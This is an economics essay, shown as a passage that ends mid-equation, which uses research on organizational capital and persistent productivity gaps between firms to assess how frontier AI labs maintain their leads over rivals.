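# Organizational capital and lasting productivity gaps between firms as a model of AI lab leads

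## The question, and how a lead is measured

Organizational capital is productive know-how that belongs to a firm as a whole. It lies in the firm's routines, its management and the working relationships among its staff, and it takes spending and experience to build. Economists use it to explain why firms in the same industry can differ widely in productivity for years, even though they buy the same inputs and are free to watch each other. Similar gaps exist in artificial intelligence (AI), where a handful of companies, the frontier labs, train models at or near the highest capability available at the time. These labs, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, stay months ahead of some competitors that also have chips, money and able researchers. To see whether organizational capital accounts for such leads, we can ask whether a rival would catch up if it obtained a leading lab's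 best ideas tomorrow.

One view is that a lead rests largely on discrete secrets, which someone can write down briefly and which give most of their benefit to whoever obtains them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took this view in 2024 in the *Lock Down the Labs* section of *Situational Awareness*. People at quantitative trading firms had told him that an hour's talk with a competitor could destroy their firm's edge, and he wrote that many of the AI labs' key algorithmic secrets could pass in a similarly short conversation. He expected American labs' secrets, if the labs could keep them, to be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power.

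The other answer is no, or not soon, because most of what puts a lab ahead is know-how that nobody holds in full. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), by engineers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains openly available models, gives a small example. It says that published research shows only what worked and leaves out the night spent debugging the program that feeds text to the chips, the sudden jumps in the model's error, and the subtle bug in the code that splits the model across machines. Tunstall, one of the playbook's co-authors, adds in a lecture, *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. A rival with only the paper would have to make those decisions again. But the playbook is an attempt to write such things down, so some of this know-how is not so much tacit as unpublished.

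Both answers may be partly true. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the RAND Corporation by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), describes insights as "often conceptually compact, broadly applicable, and easily transferable". It also found them scattered across code, documents, conversations and the minds of staff. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the testing organisation METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". So at least one leading lab thinks a competitor could gain by reading a few pages, though how much it would gain is an open question.

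The answer determines how much theft, hiring and publication can help rivals catch up. If leads rest on discrete secrets, a single spy, defector or research paper could erase one, and a leader would stay ahead mainly through security. Aschenbrenner drew that conclusion and ranked protecting algorithms above export controls on chips. If leads rest on diffuse know-how, a rival could steal the documents and still be behind, or hire several stars and gain less than it hoped, and one lab might pull ahead even while publishing freely. Past cases don't settle the question, because the ideas spread quickly but using them still took months. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, Anson Ho notes that several labs followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google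 DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release.

### What a frontier lab does

A model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model processes trillions of tokens (short pieces of text) while the training program adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts each next token better. The remaining error is the pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls this loss an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. At this stage models learn, for example, to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest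 and harmless (Kaplan 2026). Staff evaluate the model throughout by running it on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and looking for dangerous behaviour. Epoch AI found that most of a lab's computing budget goes to experiments, in which the lab learns what to put in the final training run.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

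Compute efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Ho explains it with a graph in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The graph has training compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical, and each training recipe is a rising line. A better recipe moves the line to the left, so the developer reaches the same capability with less compute. If the developer needs half as much, its efficiency has doubled, and its "effective compute" is now twice the compute it actually uses. Better algorithms or better data can raise efficiency. One of Ho's examples is gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that does much better than GPT-3 on a general knowledge test, although both were trained with the same amount of compute.

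Outsiders can rarely compare labs this way because labs usually keep their compute figures secret. Even insiders are partly guessing. McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, but conceded that it cannot see their data.

### The parallel with productivity

Economists met the same problem long before AI labs existed. Take two cement plants with identical kilns, equal hours of labour and the same fuel and limestone. One produces 100 tonnes a day and the other 150. The second plant has 1.5 times the total factor productivity of the first: output relative to all measured inputs together. In the usual notation,

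Y = A · Kᵃ · Lᵇ · Xᶜ

where Y is output, K capital, L labour and X materials, and the exponents give the weight of each input. Nobody observes A, the productivity term. Economists measure everything else and calculate A as whatever remains, so it holds know-how along with every input they failed to count.

A frontier lab's inputs are compute, staff and data, and its output is model capability. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list compute, data and algorithms as the main inputs to AI. In the productivity framework, algorithms fit better in the productivity term A, because they are knowledge of how to use the other inputs.

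Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, turned the parallel into a regression on 809 models:

logit(yᵢ) = β₀ + β · log cᵢ + δₜ + νⱼ + εᵢ

Here yᵢ is the benchmark score of model i, and the logit stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, where scores bunch up. Training compute is cᵢ, δₜ is the progress all developers share in period t, νⱼ is the developer effect, and εᵢ is whatever is specific to model i. Dividing an effect by β and raising 10 to the result gives a compute factor M, the multiple of compute that would have produced the same improvement. Estimated shared progress between the first and last periods is 0.692 and β is 0.789, so M is 10 to the power 0.692/0.789, or about 7.5. The same score would therefore have taken about 7.5 times as much compute in early 2023 as in late 2024. The same calculation converts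 a developer effect into an efficiency advantage.

The factor M is an imperfect match for total factor productivity because Mertens and colleagues count compute, except what is used for experiments, and leave out staff and spending on data. A lab that employs twice as many researchers may therefore look more efficient when it has only used more of an unmeasured input. M also can't be used to tell which of the two answers is right, since a stolen formula and a well-run engineering department would both raise it.

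### From efficiency to months

A lead is usually stated in time, and here it means the time a rival needs to reach the leader's current capability. scaling01's newsletter post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calls this the forward-looking gap. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the rival's current capability. Published figures are nearly always backward-looking, because measuring the forward-looking gap requires a forecast. Epoch AI, for instance, found that the best open-weight models (those anyone can download) have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It also calculated that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. The two gaps are equal if the rival takes as long as the leader did to make the same progress.

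Converting an efficiency advantage into time takes one step. Suppose two labs have equal compute and the leader is M times as efficient. Suppose also that efficiency across the field multiplies by g each year. After t years the rival's efficiency is gᵗ times what it was, and it draws level with the leader's present position when gᵗ = M. Taking logarithms and converting years to months gives

lead in months = 12 × ln M / ln g

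Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate g in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using results from 38 benchmarks. To learn how much capability extra compute adds when nothing else changes, they studied three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained with one recipe in several sizes. They credited efficiency with any improvement at the frontier that compute could not explain, and found that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. With g = 6, a twofold advantage corresponds to a lead of about 4.6 months, and a tenfold advantage to about 15.4 months.

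The estimate of sixfold a year is uncertain, and Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of roughly three- or fourfold a year. Ho's later best guess, which includes post-training, is tenfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold, based on the models that reached a given capability with the least compute so far. This last measure is arguably the closest to a follower's task, which is to reach a level that someone else has already reached.

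| Yearly growth in efficiency, g | Lead if M = 2 (months) | Lead if M = 10 (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 | 25.2 |
| 6 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 12.0 |
| 16 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| 60 | 2.0 | 6.7 |

The lead in time grows with the logarithm of the advantage, so going from a twofold to a tenfold advantage only a little more than triples the lead. Uncertainty about g matters about as much.

### What the conversion assumes

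The formula applies when both labs have the same, constant amount of compute. If the leader also has R times as much compute, M becomes M × R. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A rival with a tenth of the compute and half the efficiency would be 20 months behind at g = 6. If the rival's compute triples each year, its effective compute grows eighteenfold annually, and the lead from a twofold efficiency advantage shrinks from 4.6 months to 2.9.

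A harder problem is that g may depend on the thing being studied, because some of the field's progress consists of followers learning from leaders. *Are Open Models Catching Up*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, describes a cycle in which one lab jumps ahead and others then identify the key advances, reverse-engineer them and close the gap. If tighter secrecy cut a follower's pace from sixfold a year to threefold, the follower would need 7.6 months to make up a twofold lead, even if the leader learned nothing new. Progress also comes in discrete steps. Ho points out that a rival that understood every innovation on the day of release would still need a new training run of perhaps three months.

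The formula also assumes that an efficiency advantage is the same at every scale, but there is good evidence against this. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. At small scales, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. Much of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with compute. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶.

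In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to show how a lab's measure of its own progress depends on the scale at which it compares methods. A lab trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the newer model with the old methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the gain is about 3.3-fold. At the 2025 scale, the gain from the new methods is only 2.5-fold. If two labs were separated by this gap, the lead would be eight months by the first calculation and six by the second.

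A single number doesn't really capture capability either, because which company is ahead can depend on the work a customer has in mind. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's general index. On software engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

Finally, a lead in months measures how far behind the rival is, not how long the lead will last. A rival 4.6 months behind will reach the leader's present position in 4.6 months, but the leader will have advanced by then. If both keep improving at the same rate, the gap stays at 4.6 months for as long as the advantage M lasts, which could be a few months or, as with some productivity gaps between ordinary firms, many years.

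## How large and lasting productivity gaps are, and how much management explains

In a typical American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes nearly twice as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. Syverson's survey *What Determines Productivity?* (2010) reports an average gap of 0.651 in the logarithm of total factor productivity, which is a ratio of e^0.651, or 1.92. The industries are narrowly defined, with about 450 in American manufacturing. In an industry whose gap is one standard deviation wider than the average, the ratio is about 2.3.

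The figure depends somewhat on the method. Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *What Do Managers Do?*, give a range of 1.9 to 2.7 for Syverson's average ratio, depending on how total factor productivity is calculated. Hsieh and Klenow (2008), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, found wider gaps, with ratios of 4.9 among Chinese firms in 2005 and 5.0 among Indian plants in 1994. Syverson compares these with 1.92 for the United States, which overstates the contrast, because Hsieh and Klenow's own method gives 3.3 for the United States. The Chinese survey also left out small private firms, which probably makes the Chinese figure too low, and a statistical office that corrects odd returns will report narrower gaps than one that leaves them in.

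Averages like these may still combine plants with different products or equipment. Chew and colleagues (1990), as Gibbons and Henderson recount, avoided much of this problem by comparing 41 operating units of one American food company. The units used essentially the same technology and made nearly identical products for similar customers. The best unit was three times as productive as the worst, and still twice as productive after the researchers adjusted for local wages and labour supply, market size, unions, the age of equipment, product quality and local monopoly power. Secrecy is unlikely to explain the gap, since one company owned all 41 units and had no reason to keep the best unit's methods from the others.

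It may seem odd that competition allows such gaps to survive. Syverson explains it with a simple model in which a new producer pays an entry cost it cannot recover and only then discovers its productivity, A. Its profit is

π = R(A, L, D) − wL − f

where R is revenue, L labour, w the wage and f a fixed cost, and D stands for conditions in the industry, including how good the rivals are. Profit rises with A, so there is some minimum below which a producer loses money and leaves. Producers above the minimum can all stay, because the best of them cannot profitably serve the whole market. Their costs rise as they expand, or they have to cut prices to win customers who prefer another product. Competition in this model removes the worst producers without pulling the rest up to the level of the best.

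Ready-mix concrete fits the model well. It is expensive to transport, so each area is nearly a separate market. Syverson found that areas with denser construction, and therefore stronger competition, had higher average productivity and narrower gaps, mainly because the weakest plants were missing. But large gaps remained even in those areas. In Colombia, Eslava and colleagues (2004) found that gaps widened between 1982 and 1998, even though the government was opening up trade, labour and financial markets.

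### Prices and measurement error

Most of these figures come from sales, because few plants report physical quantities. Economists adjust each plant's sales with a price index for the whole industry and call the resulting measure revenue productivity. It equals physical productivity multiplied by the plant's price. The two cement plants from earlier make 100 and 150 tonnes a day from the same inputs. If the less productive plant is the only supplier in a remote valley and charges 50 percent more per tonne, both have the same sales and look equally productive. Two equally efficient plants can also appear to differ widely in productivity because one has the market power to charge more.

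Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) tested how much this matters, using 11 products for which the American census had recorded physical output. The products, such as cardboard boxes and white pan bread, hardly vary from one maker to another. According to Gibbons and Henderson, the standard deviation was 22 log points (hundredths of a natural logarithm) for revenue productivity and 26 for physical productivity. One standard deviation therefore corresponds to about 30 percent more output from the same inputs, but only about 25 percent more revenue. For these products, at least, sales figures understate the productivity gaps because efficient plants tend to charge less.

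Productivity is harder to measure when products vary in quality. Hsieh and Klenow had no quantities for most plants, so they inferred them from sales and an assumption about how customers respond to price. With this method, a plant that sells a better product appears to produce more of it. The productivity spread they infer for American plants is at least three times the one Foster and colleagues measured, partly for this reason and partly because Hsieh and Klenow cover every manufacturing industry.

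They also attribute little of the gap in revenue productivity to know-how. In their model, a plant with better methods takes on more capital and labour, sells more and lowers its price until its revenue productivity matches that of other plants. Any remaining gap comes from an obstacle or a favour, such as cheap credit for a firm with political connections. State-owned plants in China had 41 percent lower revenue productivity than private domestic ones, which is consistent with subsidies keeping them open. But ownership, age, size and region together accounted for only about 10 percent of the variance in revenue productivity in China and under 5 percent in India. Klenow (2022) adds that revenue productivity rises strongly with physical productivity, especially in developing economies. That could mean that the most efficient plants face the heaviest obstacles, or that they have the market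 power to charge high markups. Physical productivity is therefore the better guide to know-how. The capability scores of AI models don't include prices, so this problem doesn't arise for them.

Errors in the records can also widen the gaps. Hsieh and Klenow calculated how much China and India would gain if revenue productivity were equal across plants. When they discarded the most extreme 1 percent of values at each end, the gains were 87 percent for China and 128 percent for India. When they discarded 2 percent at each end, the gains fell to 69 and 106 percent. A few extreme plants account for a noticeable part of the result, but not most of it. The choice of statistical technique seems to matter less. Van Biesebroeck (2008) applied five techniques to Colombian clothing firms and found much the same spread with each.

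Unmeasured inputs, such as workers' skill or software, are a more serious worry, and the best answer is to measure more of them. Ichniowski and colleagues (1997) studied 36 finishing lines in steel mills and still found large differences in productivity after allowing for more than 25 technical features, including the age of the equipment, line speed, the quality of the incoming steel and scheduled maintenance. Measured productivity also predicts which plants survive, which it could not do if the differences were only random error. Syverson describes this link to survival as holding in nearly every country, period and industry.

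### How long the gaps last

To measure persistence, economists regress a plant's productivity this year on its productivity last year:

aₜ = ρ · aₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Here a is the logarithm of productivity relative to the industry average, e is whatever is new this year, and ρ is the part of last year's gap that carries over. Syverson reports values of about 0.6 to 0.8. After t years a fraction ρᵗ of the original gap is left, so half is gone when ρᵗ = 0.5, which gives

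half-life = ln 0.5 / ln ρ

With ρ = 0.8, the logarithm of the productivity ratio has a half-life of 3.1 years, so a lead of 1.92 to 1 shrinks to about 1.39 to 1 in that time.

| Yearly persistence, ρ | Half-life (years) | Part of the gap left after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.8 | 1% |
| 0.60 | 1.4 | 8% |
| 0.80 | 3.1 | 33% |
| 0.933 | 10 | 71% |
| 0.966 | 20 | 84% |

This calculation assumes that every part of a lead fades at the same rate, which is probably wrong. A plant may be ahead because it had a good year or because it is a better plant. *The Dynamics of Plant-Level Productivity in U.S. Manufacturing* (Ábrahám and White, 2006) separated the two, using 19,552 plants with more than 15 yearly observations between 1976 and 1999. It estimated a permanent productivity level for each plant, then measured how quickly departures from that level faded. Average persistence was only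 0.37 to 0.41, so most of a departure faded within two years. The differences between plants' permanent levels do not fade at all in the model.

In an invented example, a plant's log productivity is 0.65 above its industry's average, of which 0.40 is permanent and 0.25 is temporary with an annual persistence of 0.4. The plant starts out 1.92 times as productive as the average plant, and is still 1.52 times as productive after three years and 1.49 times after ten. The simple calculation with ρ = 0.8 gives 1.39 after three years and 1.07 after ten.

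The two sets of estimates conflict less than they appear to. Ábrahám and White's averages imply that permanent levels and temporary shocks contribute about equally to the spread between plants. A regression that did not separate them would give a persistence of about 0.68, in the middle of Syverson's range. Ábrahám and White's own estimate of 0.37 to 0.41 may also be somewhat low, since this kind of regression is biased downwards with only 15 to 24 observations per plant.

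Studies that follow plants for longer also find that part of the gap lasts. Gibbons and Henderson describe how Baily and colleagues (1992) sorted American plants into fifths by productivity. Of the plants in the top fifth in 1972, 75 percent were in the top two fifths five years later. That figure gives large plants more weight. If every plant counts equally, it drops to 47 percent, not far above the 40 percent of surviving plants that would be there by chance. Lasting leads therefore seem to belong mostly to large plants. Low productivity also lasted. Of the plants in the bottom fifth in 1972, 54 percent were in the bottom two fifths in 1982.

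Disney and colleagues (2003) followed a group of British manufacturing establishments from 1982, when the gap in logged productivity between the 90th and 10th percentiles was 1.48. Among the survivors, the gap was 0.81 in 1987 and 0.66 in 1991, so most of the narrowing happened early. We would expect this pattern if temporary differences faded and the weakest establishments closed while a more durable difference remained. Ábrahám and White note that Dwyer (1996) estimated a half-life of 10 to 20 years for productivity gaps between American textile plants.

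Telling a lasting advantage from a run of good years takes at least a decade of data. Companies have been competing to build large language models for less than a decade, so a few years at the top of the rankings is weak evidence that a lab is permanently better.

### Leading firms and the rest

Since about 2000, the most productive firms have pulled further ahead. In *The Best versus the Rest*, Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal (2019) used the accounts of firms with more than 20 employees in 24 wealthy countries. They defined the frontier as the most productive 5 percent of firms in each industry and year, about 80 companies in a typical industry. Frontier firms were three to four times as productive per worker as the others. This gap is wider than the one Syverson found, partly because the study combines many countries and partly because output per worker also depends on how much machinery each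 worker has.

Between 2001 and 2013, output per worker grew by 2.8 log points a year at frontier manufacturing firms and by 0.6 at other manufacturing firms. In services, it grew by 3.6 at frontier firms and 0.4 at the others. Over the twelve years, the ratio of output per worker at frontier firms to that at other firms therefore rose by about 30 percent in manufacturing and nearly 50 percent in services. These are among the newest figures that compare firms across so many countries, although the data end in 2014.

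The same numbers also imply a lead in time. In manufacturing the gap was about 1.3 in logarithms, or 130 log points, so the other firms, growing at 0.6 log points a year, would need more than 200 years to reach the frontier's present level. Individual firms do move much faster than the average. In AI, Ho and colleagues estimate that compute efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, an efficiency advantage of the same size would be a lead of less than nine months. Leads of a few months between labs can therefore reflect differences as large as those between good and mediocre manufacturers. A later section covers how much AI developers actually differ in efficiency.

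Higher prices explain only part of the divergence. Andrews and colleagues estimated each firm's markup and found that rising markups accounted for less than a third of it in services. More machinery per worker doesn't explain it either, since the gap in total factor productivity widened about as much. Luck is another possible explanation. They picked the frontier firms afresh each year, so a firm enters the group after a lucky year and drops out after a bad one. If luck had become more important, the gap would have widened even though no firm had a lasting advantage. But the gap still widened when they chose the frontier by three-year averages, and firms at the frontier had become more likely to stay there.

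Andrews and colleagues also estimated how quickly firms catch up with the frontier. They regressed each firm's productivity growth on its distance from the frontier the year before, so the coefficient is the share of the gap that a firm closes in a year. This share fell by almost 30 percent between the late 1990s and 2010–14, with most of the fall before the financial crisis. At the lower rate, a firm takes about 40 percent longer to close half the gap.

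The divergence has several possible causes. It was strongest in information services such as data processing and web portals, where a company can copy its product at almost no cost and so serve a huge market. An earlier OECD version of *The Best versus the Rest* suggested that know-how was spreading more slowly, perhaps because moving from an economy based on production to one based on ideas is costly for firms that are behind. It also suggested that barriers to entry might have grown, and the gap widened most in industries where governments had done least to encourage competition. Organizational capital may also contribute. Company accounts leave out most spending on training and on developing better ways of working, so the effects of that spending show up as measured productivity.

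### What surveys of management find

Syverson traces the idea that managers account for much of the difference in productivity between firms to Walker in 1887, but for a century economists had little data to test it. To collect such data, Bloom and Van Reenen's (2007) team telephoned plant managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany and asked about 18 practices in operations, monitoring, targets and incentives. The interviewers then scored each firm.

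The team took steps to reduce bias in the scores. Managers did not know they were being scored. Interviewers asked open questions, such as how the firm promoted people, rather than leading ones, such as whether it promoted by length of service. They did not discuss financial results, and most would have known nothing about the firms they called. More than 60 firms had a second interview with a different interviewer, and the correlation between the two scores was 0.73.

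Firms with higher management scores were more productive, grew faster, earned a higher return on capital and were more likely to survive. This is a useful check on the scores, because many of the practices came from management consultants and might have been just a fashion. Over half of the variation in scores was between firms in the same country and industry.

Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of management scores was associated with a productivity increase of 3.2 to 7.5 percent. The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of productivity was 32 percent, so management accounted for 10 to 23 percent of it. Noise in the management scores weakens the measured correlation. If disagreement between interviewers is a fair measure of that noise, correcting for it raises the range to about 12 to 27 percent.

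Most of the gap is therefore unexplained. A management score is also a weak guide to any single firm's productivity. If scores and productivity both roughly follow a bell curve, a score that accounts for 10 to 23 percent of the gap predicts only about 1 to 5 percent of the variance in productivity between firms. Two firms with the same score could still differ in productivity almost as much as two firms picked at random.

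Some of the rest may also come from organization. Bloom and Van Reenen asked how plants were run day to day, not about strategy, and it is easier to learn in a telephone interview that a firm holds weekly reviews than whether anyone acts on them. Gibbons and Henderson give the example of Nordstrom, a retailer that for many years asked its sales staff to use good judgment in all situations. No checklist would capture what that instruction achieves in a well-run shop. But the unexplained part also reflects workers' skills, better machines, luck and errors in the data, so it would be wrong to credit all of it to organizational capital.

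*What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2019) found a somewhat stronger link in a much larger survey, conducted with the US Census Bureau, of about 35,000 manufacturing plants in 2010 and again in 2015. Management practices accounted for more than 20 percent of the variation in productivity, as much as or more than research spending, information technology or workers' education. As in the food company, plants with the same owner differed. About 40 percent of the variation in practices was between plants of the same firm, so some of what economists call a firm's know-how may belong to a single site.

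The pattern looks different in semiconductor manufacturing, which is closer to AI development in its complexity. Macher and Mowery (2009) collected detailed records of yield (the share of chips that work) and production time. Gibbons and Henderson report that both measures varied about three times as much between firms as within them. Macher and Mowery attributed this to routines that each firm had built up for solving production problems.

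### Do good firms simply choose good management?

Management and productivity could be correlated even if management had no effect on productivity. Successful firms may have the money and time for tidy procedures, or a talented owner may choose good practices and also make other good decisions. Gibbons and Henderson concede that firms almost certainly do not adopt practices at random and that this limits any claim about causes.

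Bloom and Van Reenen tried to address this problem by finding influences on management that were unrelated to a firm's other strengths. They used the amount of competition a firm faced and whether its chief executive had inherited the job as the founder's eldest son. Both predict management scores, and firms run by these heirs have worse practices. This method gave a larger estimated effect of management on productivity than the simple correlation did, which Syverson takes as a sign that hidden third factors are not very important. The argument is weaker than it looks, because an incompetent heir can harm a factory without affecting the 18 practices, for instance by buying the wrong machines, and competition can raise productivity without changing them.

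Studies of what happens when a firm changes a practice are more convincing. Lazear (2000) studied a company that installed car windscreens and switched its workers from hourly wages to payment for each piece of work. Productivity rose by 44 percent. About half of the increase came from stronger incentives, and the rest came from a change in who worked there. Because a practice can work by attracting better people, a rival that copies it may have to wait for its workforce to change before it sees the full gain.

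The best evidence on broader management comes from a randomized trial in India. For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues recruited 17 large textile firms near Mumbai, hired a consulting company to advise them for free, and randomly assigned the firms to treatment or control. At the 14 treatment plants, the consultants spent a month diagnosing problems and four months helping managers introduce 38 practices, such as recording defects, maintaining looms regularly and keeping track of stock. The six control plants received only the diagnosis. Productivity in the treatment plants rose by 17 percent in the first year through better quality, less waste and smaller inventories. Because assignment was random, better firms choosing better management can't explain the result. The sample was small, though, and the plants were badly run at the start, with rubbish on the floor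 and managers who had little idea of what was in the storeroom, so a well-run company would probably gain less.

The practices were not secret. Most were standard in factories elsewhere, and the owners could have paid for the same advice. Many owners said they had not heard of a practice or did not think it would be profitable. Firms also fail to copy practices they know about and want, for reasons covered later.

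The researchers returned in 2017, about nine years after the trial began, and published the results in *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020). The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often after a manager left or because the directors had too little time, but were still clearly ahead of the control plants in management and performance. Many practices had spread to other plants of the same firms, but few to other firms in the study. The lead from a five-month intervention had therefore lasted about nine years, although competitors in the same area could have copied it.

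Evidence from the Marshall Plan supports the same conclusion over a longer period. In the 1950s, the United States paid for Italian managers to visit American companies and learn their methods, and helped Italian firms buy advanced American machines. *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli, 2019) compares participating firms with similar applicants that missed out because the United States unexpectedly cut the budget. Firms that sent managers were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and productivity were still pulling ahead of the comparison firms 15 years later. Firms that received only machines also improved, but their gains levelled off after some years. Firms that received both gained more than the sum of the two separate effects.

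## What organizational capital is, and how it differs from a secret

The Indian textile plants stayed ahead for years with methods that any competitor could have looked up, so they must have gained more than information. Economists call the rest organizational capital, or organization capital, but disagree about where it lies. It could be in what a firm knows about its staff, in its routines, in the plant as a whole or in a few key people.

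### The main definitions

*Organization Capital* (Prescott and Visscher, 1980) defined organizational capital as information that a firm gathers about its employees, teams and production processes. QuantEcon's *Organization Capital*, a lecture that works through the paper's model, begins with the matching of workers to jobs. Some workers are better at tasks that need constant attention to detail and others at broadly defined work, but nobody knows which when the firm hires them. Recruits therefore start in a trial job, where a supervisor gets one noisy signal of their aptitude each period. The firm then assigns them to one kind of work or the other.

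Longer trials lead to fewer mistakes. If the noise in one signal is as large as the variation in aptitude between workers, the firm puts 25 percent of them in the wrong job after one period, 17 percent after three and 7 percent after twenty. But a growing firm has to fill jobs quickly. In the lecture's example, half of the workforce is on trial and a tenth of the staff leave each period. A firm of constant size can observe each recruit for about 5.6 periods and misplaces about 13 percent of its workers. A firm growing by 30 percent a period can observe each recruit for only 0.9 periods and misplaces about 26 percent. The information is capital in the ordinary sense, since the firm gives up some output now to produce more later, and it has to give up more to build the information quickly.

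Prescott and Visscher also count as organizational capital the knowledge of which people work well together and the skills that employees learn on the job. Some of this can be written down. In their model, the firm's knowledge of a worker's aptitude consists of two numbers, its best estimate and the precision of that estimate. A rival that stole the personnel files would gain little unless it also hired the workers. Even then, as QuantEcon points out, people who are productive in one firm may be less so in another, where they don't know the computer system, the customers or whom to ask when something goes wrong.

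In *Skills*, a chapter of *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Nelson and Winter (1982) put more weight on knowledge that people can use but can't fully explain. They describe a person's skill as a smooth sequence of actions in which each step triggers the next, and the person makes most of the choices without noticing. One of their examples is the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that swimmers stay afloat partly by never quite emptying their lungs, though few of them know it. A firm's counterpart to a skill is a routine, a regular way of doing things that a group carries out without any one member knowing all of it.

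Routines also serve as the firm's memory. Firms "remember by doing", according to AcaWiki's summary of *An evolutionary theory of economic change*. Levitt and March (1988) add that routines pass on the lessons of an experience to people who never had it. A new engineer at an AI lab might learn to save a copy of the model before every change to the data without ever hearing about the lost training run that led to the rule.

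This definition includes the relationships among staff. *Applying organizational routines in understanding organizational change* (Becker, Lazaric, Nelson and Winter, 2005) distinguishes the recipe in a routine from the way people divide and coordinate the work. Two firms can follow the same recipe differently. French companies that adopted ISO 9000, an international quality standard, reproduced their existing lines of authority, while in German companies the standard strengthened the autonomy of skilled workers. A routine also involves a truce, in which people with conflicting interests have settled who does what, so a rival that copied the recipe would still have to reach its own truce.

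Foss (2002), in *Bounded Rationality and Tacit Knowledge in the Organizational Capabilities Approach*, objects that "routine" covers too much, including rules of thumb, organizational processes, memory and incentives, and that Nelson and Winter do not trace routines back to individuals' choices. This criticism is fair. If every regular activity in an AI lab is a routine, attributing the lab's lead to routines explains little until someone identifies the ones that matter. Argyres (2021), in *Virtual Special Issue*, wrote that researchers still poorly understood what organizational capabilities consist of and how firms build them.

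The distinction closest to the question about AI labs comes from Atkeson and Kehoe (2002), in *Measuring Organization Capital*, who separate a plant's blueprint from its accumulated knowledge of how to use it. A new plant has the best blueprint available but little experience. Its output is

y = z · A¹⁻ᵛ · F(k, l)ᵛ

where F combines capital k and labour l, z is the productivity that all plants share, and A is the plant's own productivity. The exponent v is less than 1, so returns diminish as the plant expands. A starts at the level that the blueprint allows and then changes each year by a random factor that depends on the plant's age.

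Atkeson and Kehoe could not observe A, so they inferred it from employment, because in their model a plant with a higher A employs more people. The share of the labour force employed by a group of American plants grew about sevenfold as the plants aged from new to 20 years old. If employment is a good guide to A, plants keep learning for two decades. But a plant can also grow because it wins customers, and the model does not separate learning from new technology that an old plant adopts. Some of the measured capital may therefore be later blueprints.

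Atkeson and Kehoe estimate that organization capital in American manufacturing is worth two-thirds as much as physical capital. Between 1959 and 1999, workers received 72.9 percent of manufacturing output and the owners of physical capital 18.4 percent, which leaves 8.7 percent unexplained. Atkeson and Kehoe attribute about 4 percent of output to organization capital. These results depend heavily on the return that investors require, which Atkeson and Kehoe set at 5.7 percent a year. At 8 percent, the unexplained share of output falls to 5.1 percent, and at 11.25 percent it disappears. Their later paper, *Modeling and Measuring Organization Capital* (2005), estimates that organization capital provides more than 40 percent of what plant owners receive from all intangible capital.

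Atkeson and Kehoe treat this knowledge as part of the organization itself. Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou (2013), in *Organization Capital and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, instead place it in essential managers and technical staff, whom they call key talent. In the simplest version of their model, a firm's output is

y = z · (K + e^ε · O)

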